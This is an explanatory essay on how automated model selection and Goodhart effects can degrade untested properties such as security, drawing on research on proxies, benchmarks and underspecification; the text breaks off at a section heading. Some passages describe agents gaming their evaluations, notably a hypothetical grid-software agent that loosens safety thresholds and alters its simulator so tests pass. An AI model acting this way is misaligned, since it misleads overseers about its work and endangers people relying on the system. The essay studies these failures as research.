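# Evaluation blind spots in automated model selection

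## Automated selection and what a missing test does to it

A selection process is an automatic procedure that scores a set of candidates and keeps the best. The candidates may be AI models, computer programs, or agents (models equipped with tools to carry out tasks over many steps). Their scores come from a shared set of tests, called an evaluation set, or a test suite when the candidates are programs. Selection processes are common in AI development because candidates are easy to produce but slow to judge by hand. However, a quality that no test measures cannot count for or against a candidate, so developers cannot tell from the scores whether the winner has more or less of it than its rivals.

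The most routine case arises in training, when a developer saves copies of a model along the way, known as checkpoints, and keeps one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower kind of task), mostly in mathematics. Each run left 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from, and in the median run the best was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. The choice can be automated. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rule that scores each checkpoint from the training logs, using only the hardest few per cent of recent examples. In one version, the rule saves only the best-scoring checkpoint so far, as the model to deploy, so the others can't be tested later for something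 else.

An organisation that buys a model makes the same kind of choice among vendors' products, usually using benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Microsoft's documentation for its model catalogue, for instance, tells customers to compare benchmark scores for quality, safety, cost and throughput. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how they choose language models. The interviewees found raw scores hard to interpret. They also said that such scores would incline them to pick the top scorer, which is what an automatic rule would do, and pass over models that might do equally well in practice and fit the city's other values better.

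The third case is a loop that edits an agent's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. (Some papers call this a harness.) *Self-Harness* (2026) describes one such loop. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures into patterns. The same model then reads those patterns and proposes small edits to its own scaffold. Regression tests check that each edit has not broken what worked before. The loop merges the edits that pass, logs the ones that fail, and repeats with the new scaffold. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed throughout, so the evaluator has the same blind spots in every round.

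These cases differ in selection pressure, meaning how many candidates the process compares or how many rounds it runs. A fine-tuning run provides at most a few dozen checkpoints to compare, while a loop can run for as long as someone pays for the computing.

### Four kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is something that matters to the user but that the evaluation set cannot detect. The simplest kind is an omitted property, which has no test at all. Microsoft's model rankings covered only quality, cost and throughput until the company added safety in June 2025. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced the new ranking, which is based on how often a model gives in to prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. The prompts cover seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Liu acknowledges that no single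 open benchmark covers all of model safety, so the new ranking reduced the blind spot but did not eliminate it.

Sometimes a test exists for a property but does not cover some kinds of input. Amsterdam's civil servants work in Dutch, while most benchmarks are in English, and Samson and colleagues point out that performance does not transfer reliably between languages. A model can therefore score high for factual accuracy on questions unlike any that the city will ask. Machine-translating the questions only partly helps, because the translation introduces errors.

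A test can also run faulty code without detecting the fault. Every test has an oracle, the rule that determines whether a result passes or fails. Suppose a test creates a user account and then logs in, and its oracle checks only that the login succeeds. A program that stores the password as readable text would pass, even though the test ran the faulty line. More login tests with the same oracle would not catch the fault, but an oracle that checks what the program stored would.

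The last case is a deployment condition that the tests never reproduce. For example, a test harness (the software that runs the tests and records the results) might send a banking program one request at a time. In service, two withdrawals from one account arrive together, each reads the balance before the other has changed it, and the bank pays out twice. The tests cover the withdrawal function with realistic inputs and correct oracles, but they miss this fault because it appears only when requests overlap.

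These kinds overlap. The readable password fits under both "no security test" and "weak oracle". The distinction is useful mainly because the kinds need different repairs: a new test, new inputs to an old test, a stricter oracle, or a more realistic harness.

Two other problems also make a winner look better than it is. If test answers have leaked into a model's training data, its score overstates the property the test measures, and new questions of the same kind will reveal the error. They won't reveal a blind spot, because in that case the score is accurate for what the test measures. If a candidate can alter its own scoring, its score is no longer evidence of its quality, whatever the tests cover.

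### A numerical example

Each of the N candidates in a pool has a measured quality, F, such as how reliably its code does what the user asked, and an omitted quality, S, such as how well that code resists attack. Both are put on a standard scale, so that across the pool each follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation r measures how F and S are related. At r = 1 they rise together in exact proportion, at r = 0 a candidate's F carries no information about its S, and at negative values candidates with higher F tend to have lower S.

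The process keeps the candidate with the highest F. To find what happens to S, split it into a part that follows F and a part that does not:

S = rF + √(1 − r²) · Z

Here Z is a third standard normal quantity, independent of F. The process compares candidates on F alone, so the winner's Z is an ordinary draw with an average of 0. That leaves the first term:

expected S of the winner = r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

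The expected maximum has no simple general formula, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page by the writer Gwern, lists it as about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The same calculation gives 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected F | Expected S, r = 0.5 | Expected S, r = 0 | Expected S, r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
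| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.97 |

With r = 0.5, the untested property rises half as fast as the tested one. The winner of 100 is at about the 89th percentile for security, which is good but lower than a user would guess from a score in the top one per cent. With r = 0, selection has no effect on S, so the user gets the security of a candidate picked at random. With r = −0.3, selection makes security worse. The winner's S of −0.75 is at about the 23rd percentile, below most of the candidates it beat.

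These are averages, and Z still varies from one winner to the next. At r = −0.3 and N = 100, the winner falls below the pool's mean for S in roughly 78 selections out of 100, so whether a single winner is secure is weak evidence about r. The effect also grows slowly with N. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the winner's expected F by 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by 0.73. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore raises F by less than the last and, where r is negative, lowers S by less.

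If a user values one unit of S as much as one unit of F, selection at r = −0.3 is still a net benefit, since F rises by more than three times what S loses. It becomes a net loss once a unit of S is worth more than about 3.3 units of F. A slight loss of speed is unlikely to matter that much, but a loss of security easily could, because one exploitable flaw can do more harm than all the working features do good.

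Much of the disagreement over blind spots is about the sign of r, and there is no reason to expect the same sign everywhere. Samson and colleagues compared more than 30 models for use in Dutch and found that higher quality consistently came with higher energy use and cost, so r is negative if S is low energy use and cost. Social bias was largely independent of both quality and cost, so its r is near zero. For function and security in code, r can have either sign. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmony Harness* that an edit to an agent scaffold may raise the pass rate by loosening a verification step, but better scaffolds often improved both function and security on the secure-coding benchmarks they used. Because r depends on the pair of properties and the pool of candidates, a figure from one pool may not hold in another.

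The top scorer on F is seldom the top scorer on S, even when F and S are closely related, so we can infer very little about r from a change of leader. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a pool of 100 needs a correlation of about 0.91 before the same candidate has an even chance of leading on both. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) randomly split 12 language-model benchmarks into six visible and six hidden, and the leading model changed in 92 per cent of 500 splits. That is a good reason to distrust a claim that some model is "number one", but it is compatible with a positive r, in which case the visible winner is still well above average on the hidden tests.

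### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which require only a process that picks high scorers.

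One mechanism is selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. Let the score M equal the true quality G plus random error. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G but probably also a lucky error, so its G tends to be lower than its M. If quality and error vary equally across the pool, luck accounts for half of the winner's expected lead, however large the pool. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which selects players who are better than average but not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because harder selection still raises G, though by less than it raises M.

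Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score can bring no measurable gain over simply using the last one, even when the best and worst checkpoints differ by several points. Across 60 mathematical runs, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their accuracy on about 300 validation examples and then tested them on separate questions. The chosen checkpoints beat the last checkpoint of the run by an average of 0.01 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.33 to +0.35). Luck may not be the whole explanation, because in many runs the last checkpoint may already have been close to the best.

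Random error in measuring F weakens the score's correlation with everything else, including S. If half the variance in the scores is error, the winner of 100 at r = −0.3 has an expected S of about −0.53 instead of −0.75. Measuring F more precisely therefore strengthens whatever effect selection already had on S, the untested property, whether good or bad.

The other mechanism is selection into extreme cases, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. The relation between score and goal holds among the ordinary candidates on which it was first observed, but fails among the unusual ones that hard selection turns up. They give two possible reasons. The relation may have been a simplification that fitted well enough in the middle of the range, or the world may work differently beyond some point, as wind speed follows a different relation to height above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Among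 ordinary coding agents, a higher pass rate might go with more careful work and hence better security, while the last few points of pass rate come from dropping checks that get in the way. An r of 0.5 measured on the ordinary agents would then give a badly wrong forecast of the winner's security. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and judges the extremal one harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

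The numerical example rules this out by assumption, since S follows the same straight line at every level of F. The other half of the dispute is whether this holds for real candidates. Wang reports an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 when all benchmark scores move together and equals the number of benchmarks when they are unrelated. For 295 models on 12 benchmarks it was 2.11, and for the better-scoring half of them it was 4.80, so scores were less correlated among the stronger models. But keeping only the top half of any pool weakens correlations by itself. This happens in the normal example too, even though the line linking S to F, and therefore the winner's expected S, does not change. Showing that r fails at the top would require showing that the slope changes there. Effective dimensionality also doesn't always rise among stronger models. On a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, it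 fell from 7.12 to 5.71 among the leading models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. When large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come increasingly from candidates with a huge gap, and further optimisation can become useless for the goal (the "weak" form of the law) or harmful to it (the "strong" form). Optimisation can also become harmful when a resource is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a content recommender that divides a fixed capacity among four qualities, only two of which count towards its score. As optimisation proceeds, total value to the designers rises, levels off, and then falls as the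 two scored qualities take capacity from the other two.

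## The view that untested properties are traded away

The recommender loses value because its four qualities share one limited capacity. The view that selection actively harms untested properties generalises from cases like this. A process can score higher by giving up anything that uses resources but earns no score. Under enough selection pressure, the correlation r between tested and untested quality would then turn negative, whatever it was among ordinary candidates.

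In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model, the state of the world has L attributes that matter to a designer, each with a minimum value. The designer's utility (a number for how good a state is) increases with every attribute. Raising any attribute also uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are feasible, so the designer can't have the most of everything at once. An optimiser works on a proxy, a stand-in for utility that depends on only J of the L attributes. It moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little else about the path it takes.

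They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose instead that it settled on a state where one omitted attribute, say security, was above its minimum. Lowering security slightly would reduce the cost without changing the proxy, which does not depend on security. One of the measured attributes could then be raised within the cost limit. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the process could not have settled.

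Theorem 1 does not establish harm, since the gains in measured attributes may be worth more than the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition for harm, which is that for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the cost limit and have a utility of at least u is compact. This means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either too costly or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy can bring utility to or below any u, however low, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The converse is also true: if every incomplete proxy is harmful in this sense, the condition holds. One way to meet the condition is through diminishing returns, where each attribute adds less and less utility for its cost as its level rises.

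### The recommender in numbers

The recommender's attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), with a utility of 17. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, but maximising revenue plus engagement leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a utility of 14.14.

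The table shows one possible route, in which revenue and engagement rise together. The increase comes first from spare capacity (the squares add up to only 93 at the start) and then from shrinking diversity and well-being in proportion.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 17.00 |
| 2.74 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5.48 | 18.48 |
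| 5.00 | 4.60 | 5.37 | 10.00 | 19.97 |
| 6.00 | 3.44 | 4.02 | 12.00 | 19.46 |
| 6.50 | 2.56 | 2.99 | 13.00 | 18.55 |
| 6.88 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 13.76 | 17.02 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises almost to its maximum before it falls. The system becomes worse than at the start only when the proxy passes about 13.77, in the last 4 per cent of its climb from 4 to 14.14. Until then, a designer who compared the system with its starting point would conclude that the proxy was working.

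The result also depends on the starting point. From (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a utility of 8, the same optimisation still ends at 14.14, a large improvement. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) makes this kind of objection to Theorem 2, which guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth also points out that compactness excludes every utility function with a floor, although a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

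Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation of the proxy must then leave the designer worse off. It is easy to believe that the condition holds for a program that handles payments, because no set of features would make up for having no security. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender at (2, 2, 6, 7) narrowly fails it, since a state with no diversity can still reach a utility of 17.32, but optimisation still causes harm because diversity and well-being are lost together.

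### Paying for the measured task

Economists had already found a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills in standardised tests. In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and does some of the unmeasured task willingly, without extra pay. The employer chooses a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus is:

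best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much a unit of effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other. C₂₂ is how much a unit of effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces.

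If the ratio is 0.5 and both kinds of effort are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the unmeasured effort is worth 3 instead, the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer would do better to penalise measured performance. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than B₁. Noise in the measurement brings the best bonus closer to zero when the worker dislikes risk.

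Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor. The customer can measure the contractor's punctuality but not their care, and the work is worthless without some care. The contractor can shift effort freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality leads them to put all their effort into it. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide the time as the customer prefers. The evidence for the model is indirect. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure.

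If customers choose AI models by coding benchmarks, a developer has a reason to move staff and training data from security to coding when it builds its next model. This could happen even when each customer only picks from a list of finished models, which the comparison itself does not change.

### When a selection process meets the conditions

Both models need a real trade-off and something that can exploit it, and choosing among ready-made models may provide neither. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that there is always another state with slightly less security and a slightly higher score, but a finite pool may not contain one. Suppose a pool of recommenders contains (3, 3, 3, 3), (2, 2, 6, 7) and (5, 5, 5, 5). A selection process that scores only revenue and engagement, the first two numbers, picks (5, 5, 5, 5), which is also the best feasible state. If someone adds (7, 7, 1, 0), the process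 picks that instead, and utility drops from 20 to 15.

Candidates also need not lie on the same frontier. In this pool, the recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) beats the one at (3, 3, 3, 3) on every property, as a well-trained model may beat a poorly trained one. If most of the variation in a pool is of this kind, choosing on tested properties improves the untested ones too.

Selection on noise, the mildest Goodhart mechanism, makes part of the winner's lead illusory but does no harm. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate in *Photons = Tokens* that the real share of the lead is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. At ρ = 0.8, 64 per cent of the lead is real. However, they assume that the noise is independent of quality, which rules out a trade-off.

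A loop that edits its own candidates comes closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser, because it can create the missing neighbours. If dropping a security check lets an agent finish a few more tasks within its time limit, the edit will raise the score and the loop will keep it. If the check takes almost no time and never blocks a correct solution, dropping it will not raise the score, so the loop will not favour the less secure version. Whether such loops lose safety in practice therefore has to be measured, as later experiments on self-improving agents have done.

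### Later theorems

Recent theorems replace the resource limit with assumptions about probability and describe what happens to the goal as the process accepts only higher and higher scores. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form of Goodhart's law to the weak and strong ones. In the benign form, the score stops distinguishing among the top candidates, but the goal still reaches its maximum. They also define the strong form more strictly, requiring the goal to fall to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect is benign when very large values are more common in the goal than in the gap between score and goal, and it becomes weak and then strong as very large values become more common in the gap.

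The "strong" label can apply even when the user ends up no worse off than with a random pick. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gap is independent of the goal but occasionally enormous. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average for an unselected candidate, so the user loses the whole benefit of selection. For the result to be worse than a random pick, the gap has to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the worst candidates have the most extreme gaps and the expected goal falls without limit.

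In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normally distributed goals and gaps, the winner's expected goal is proportional to the variance of the goal plus its covariance with the gap. This sum is negative only if the gap varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is low. The earlier example with r = −0.3 fits the formula and has the same break-even point.

The degree of selection at which harm begins varies enormously. For gaps with frequent extremes, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a user whose score correlates at 0.99 with the goal should be no more selective than the top 14 per cent. In another of their cases, where both goal and gap have frequent extremes, harm began only at about one candidate in four million, which is far more selective than choosing one of 30 checkpoints.

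Majka and El-Mhamdi also simulated a choice among 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a score that underestimated how addictive the content would be but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. A process that only picks from a list can therefore choose very badly without moving any resources, if the list is long and the gap between the score and the goal has extreme values. They call for studies of how common such gaps are in real applications. Without them, it is hard to tell which theorem applies to a given evaluation set.

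A score can cause harm even when it includes everything that matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute but weigh the attributes differently from the designer. They prove that for every point on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads to it. In the recommender, weights of 100 for revenue and 1 for each other attribute give a utility of about 10.3, lower than the 14.14 from leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist and can't say how likely a designer is to end up with one.

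Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable optimiser will normally cause harm. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, though this second step is tampering rather than a blind spot. A designer could forbid either trick after spotting it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that too many others exist to list in advance.

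Marklund and colleagues support this with a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain, which they estimate is impractically large in complex settings. The basic theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and they argue that the bound would remain large. The independence assumption is the main weakness in applying this to software, where a test for one kind of carelessness may well reveal something about other kinds.

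### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Other researchers have proposed penalties for changing the world too much, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the extreme version, in which the omitted attributes stay at their starting values. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy then also increases utility. In the recommender, keeping diversity at 6 and well-being at 7 allows revenue and engagement to rise to 2.74 each. This raises utility to 18.48, which achieves about half of the possible improvement.

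It is hard for a designer to protect attributes that nobody has listed or measured. A rule that rejects any program less secure than its predecessor needs a security test, and once that test exists, security is no longer a blind spot. A penalty on the size of each edit needs no such test, but it does not reliably protect security, because a one-line edit can remove a password check.

The second remedy is to revise the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At regular intervals the designer checks the current state and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. The proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most utility per unit of the limited resource. In the recommender these are the attributes with the lowest values, so revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start. On the route in the table, diversity and revenue become equal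 at about 4.79. Utility is then 19.95, and the designer should change the proxy or stop the optimiser.

This guarantee holds only if the optimiser lowers an omitted attribute no further than it needs to in order to raise a measured one, moves slowly enough for the designer to react, and does not obstruct the designer's changes. If it can waste resources freely, the designer can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

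Combining the remedies gives the best result in theory. Each round's proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, while the others stay fixed. From (2, 2, 6, 7), the first round balances revenue against well-being and the second balances engagement against diversity. Together they bring utility to 19.90. Two more rounds, one for revenue and engagement and one for diversity and well-being, reach (5, 5, 5, 5) exactly.

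Neth objects that this procedure requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and it is unclear why a designer who could do that would use a proxy. Neth's weaker alternative stops when things get worse, so the designer only needs to be able to tell whether they are getting better or worse. For a selection process, a broad audit of the current winner every few rounds could serve this purpose, and would take less work than testing every candidate. But the auditors would have to check security before anyone knew that it was getting worse.

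## The view that untested properties improve along with tested ones

The optimistic view of blind spots is that most untested properties improve along with tested ones, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The correlation between tested and untested quality, r, would then usually be positive. Selecting models on a few tests would also improve many qualities that those tests don't measure, and these qualities wouldn't need tests of their own.

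The evidence for this view is strong when the properties are abilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, and found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of benchmarks. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. A buyer who knows only how well a model does school mathematics can therefore make a fair guess at how it will do on medical questions.

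### Extracting a common factor

Ren and colleagues reduce the 12 benchmarks to a single number with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a table, here one with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They first put every column on the same standard scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. The method then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the differences could be increased just by making the weights larger. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score. If all the benchmarks rise and fall together, the weights are nearly equal and the score is close to a simple average. Llama-3 70B Instruct, one of the strongest models in the table, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5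 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

The share of the table's variation that this one number captures depends on how closely the benchmarks are related. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation c, the share is:

share captured = (1 + (b − 1) × c) ÷ b

The common factor would explain 8 per cent of the variance in scores across 12 unrelated benchmarks. It would explain 70 per cent across 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675, and Ren and colleagues measured 70.8. The common factor is therefore another way of expressing the average correlation and adds no separate evidence for it.

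The method also finds a first component in any table, so it cannot show that models have a single underlying ability. A simpler explanation is that larger training runs improve nearly everything in the table at once. Among base models, which have not yet had chat training, the capabilities score had a correlation of 0.965 with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

The same assumption of equal correlations gives the best argument for a short evaluation set. Suppose a process picks the one of 100 candidates with the highest average on k benchmarks, and the user cares about a benchmark it never ran. The correlation between the average and the untested benchmark is c ÷ √((1 + (k − 1) × c) ÷ k), and the winner's expected result follows from the earlier formula.

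| Benchmarks in the evaluation set | Correlation with the missing benchmark | Winner's expected result on it (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.91 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| No limit | 0.82 | 2.06 |

A model selected on one benchmark already scores at about the 95th percentile on the benchmark left out. Adding nine more benchmarks after the third raises that score by only 0.11 standard deviations. If everything that matters to the user belongs to this family of abilities, a broad test suite is mostly a waste of money.

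However, the correlation of 0.675 comes from a pool of models ranging from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 70 billion and more, and few buyers choose from so wide a range. If the candidates' scores are spread half as widely and the underlying relation is the same, the correlation drops to about 0.42 and the winner's advantage on the missing benchmark halves. The common factor is most useful for rejecting weak models, which a buyer could probably have rejected without it.

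### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether benchmarks that developers present as tests of safety follow the same factor. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the rise in its safety scores as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing" in their title. They adjusted every score so that higher means safer, then computed its rank correlation with the capabilities score. Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. They also computed each safety score's rank correlation with training compute, using the 21 models for which they had compute estimates.

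| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
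| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy tests | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful in cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 | −0.86 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.)

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. This worried Ren and colleagues, but it helps someone choosing a model, because selecting on capability alone would also pick models that repeat fewer myths and recognise more moral norms. They accept this, and advise safety researchers to leave such properties to scaling and work on problems that will persist as models scale.

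In the bottom rows of the table, more capable models tend to do worse. By the earlier formula, the most capable of 100 models would on average be at about the 5th percentile for resisting sycophancy. For jailbreaks, the correlation is close to the r = −0.3 of the numerical example, but 26 models are too few to establish its sign. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.6 to +0.1, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same families. The interval for sycophancy is well below zero.

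A high correlation with capability can also mean that a benchmark doesn't measure the property it is meant to measure. QuALITY is in the table because researchers used it in experiments on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but it is a reading comprehension test. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language questions to test whether a model resists manipulation. Its correlation with capability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the original questions. Both versions seem to measure mainly how well a model understands language.

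Whether calibration seems to improve with capability depends on the metric. A calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Using the same answers for both metrics, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given confidence. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the second term gives it a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. An overconfident model that is always 95 per cent confident and right 85 per cent of the time gets 0.01 + 0.1275, or about 0.14. The overconfident model therefore gets the better Brier score, and anyone who relied on that score would conclude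 that calibration improves with capability.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, and the text games test whether it does wrong itself. The researchers warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, and found that plausible arguments predicted them poorly throughout the study.

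### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the main reply to the optimistic view. Developers usually judge a finished model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such examples but behave differently elsewhere.

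Their experiments train the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The copies do equally well on the usual held-out test. Stress tests then measure behaviour that the held-out test leaves out. If a good held-out score were enough to determine that behaviour, the copies would agree on the stress tests too.

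Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged about 76 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged about 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The researchers also found that medical models that were equally good at detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

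Language models that score almost the same on one test can differ far more on another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. One stress test swapped subject and object, so a model had to recognise that "the judge thanked the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

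Choosing among these copies by their ordinary score would amount to choosing at random on the stress test, as in the r = 0 column of the numerical example, so the user would get a stress-test performance that depended on the random seed. Selection doesn't make the omitted property worse here, because a copy gains nothing on the ordinary test by being worse at pixelated images, whereas the recommender gained by giving up diversity.

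Leaving a property to chance can still mean losing accuracy. If the accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 classifiers would score about 25 per cent and the worst about 14. A developer who also ran the stress test could choose the best one and lose almost nothing on ordinary photographs. For a property like this, the extra test gains about five points over the average result of selecting on the usual score alone.

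The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different pools. Ren and colleagues compared models that differ enormously in size and training, and those differences affect many properties together. D'Amour and colleagues held size and training fixed. They also tested a second group of classifiers trained on far more data, which did much better on both ordinary and pixelated photographs, as the optimistic view predicts. If one pool contained both groups, selection on the ordinary score would reliably pick a classifier from the better group, which has the higher average on the stress test. The choice within that group would again be a matter of luck.

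So the optimistic view applies better to a buyer comparing very different products than to a developer choosing among seeds or neighbouring checkpoints.

### Strong models in 2026

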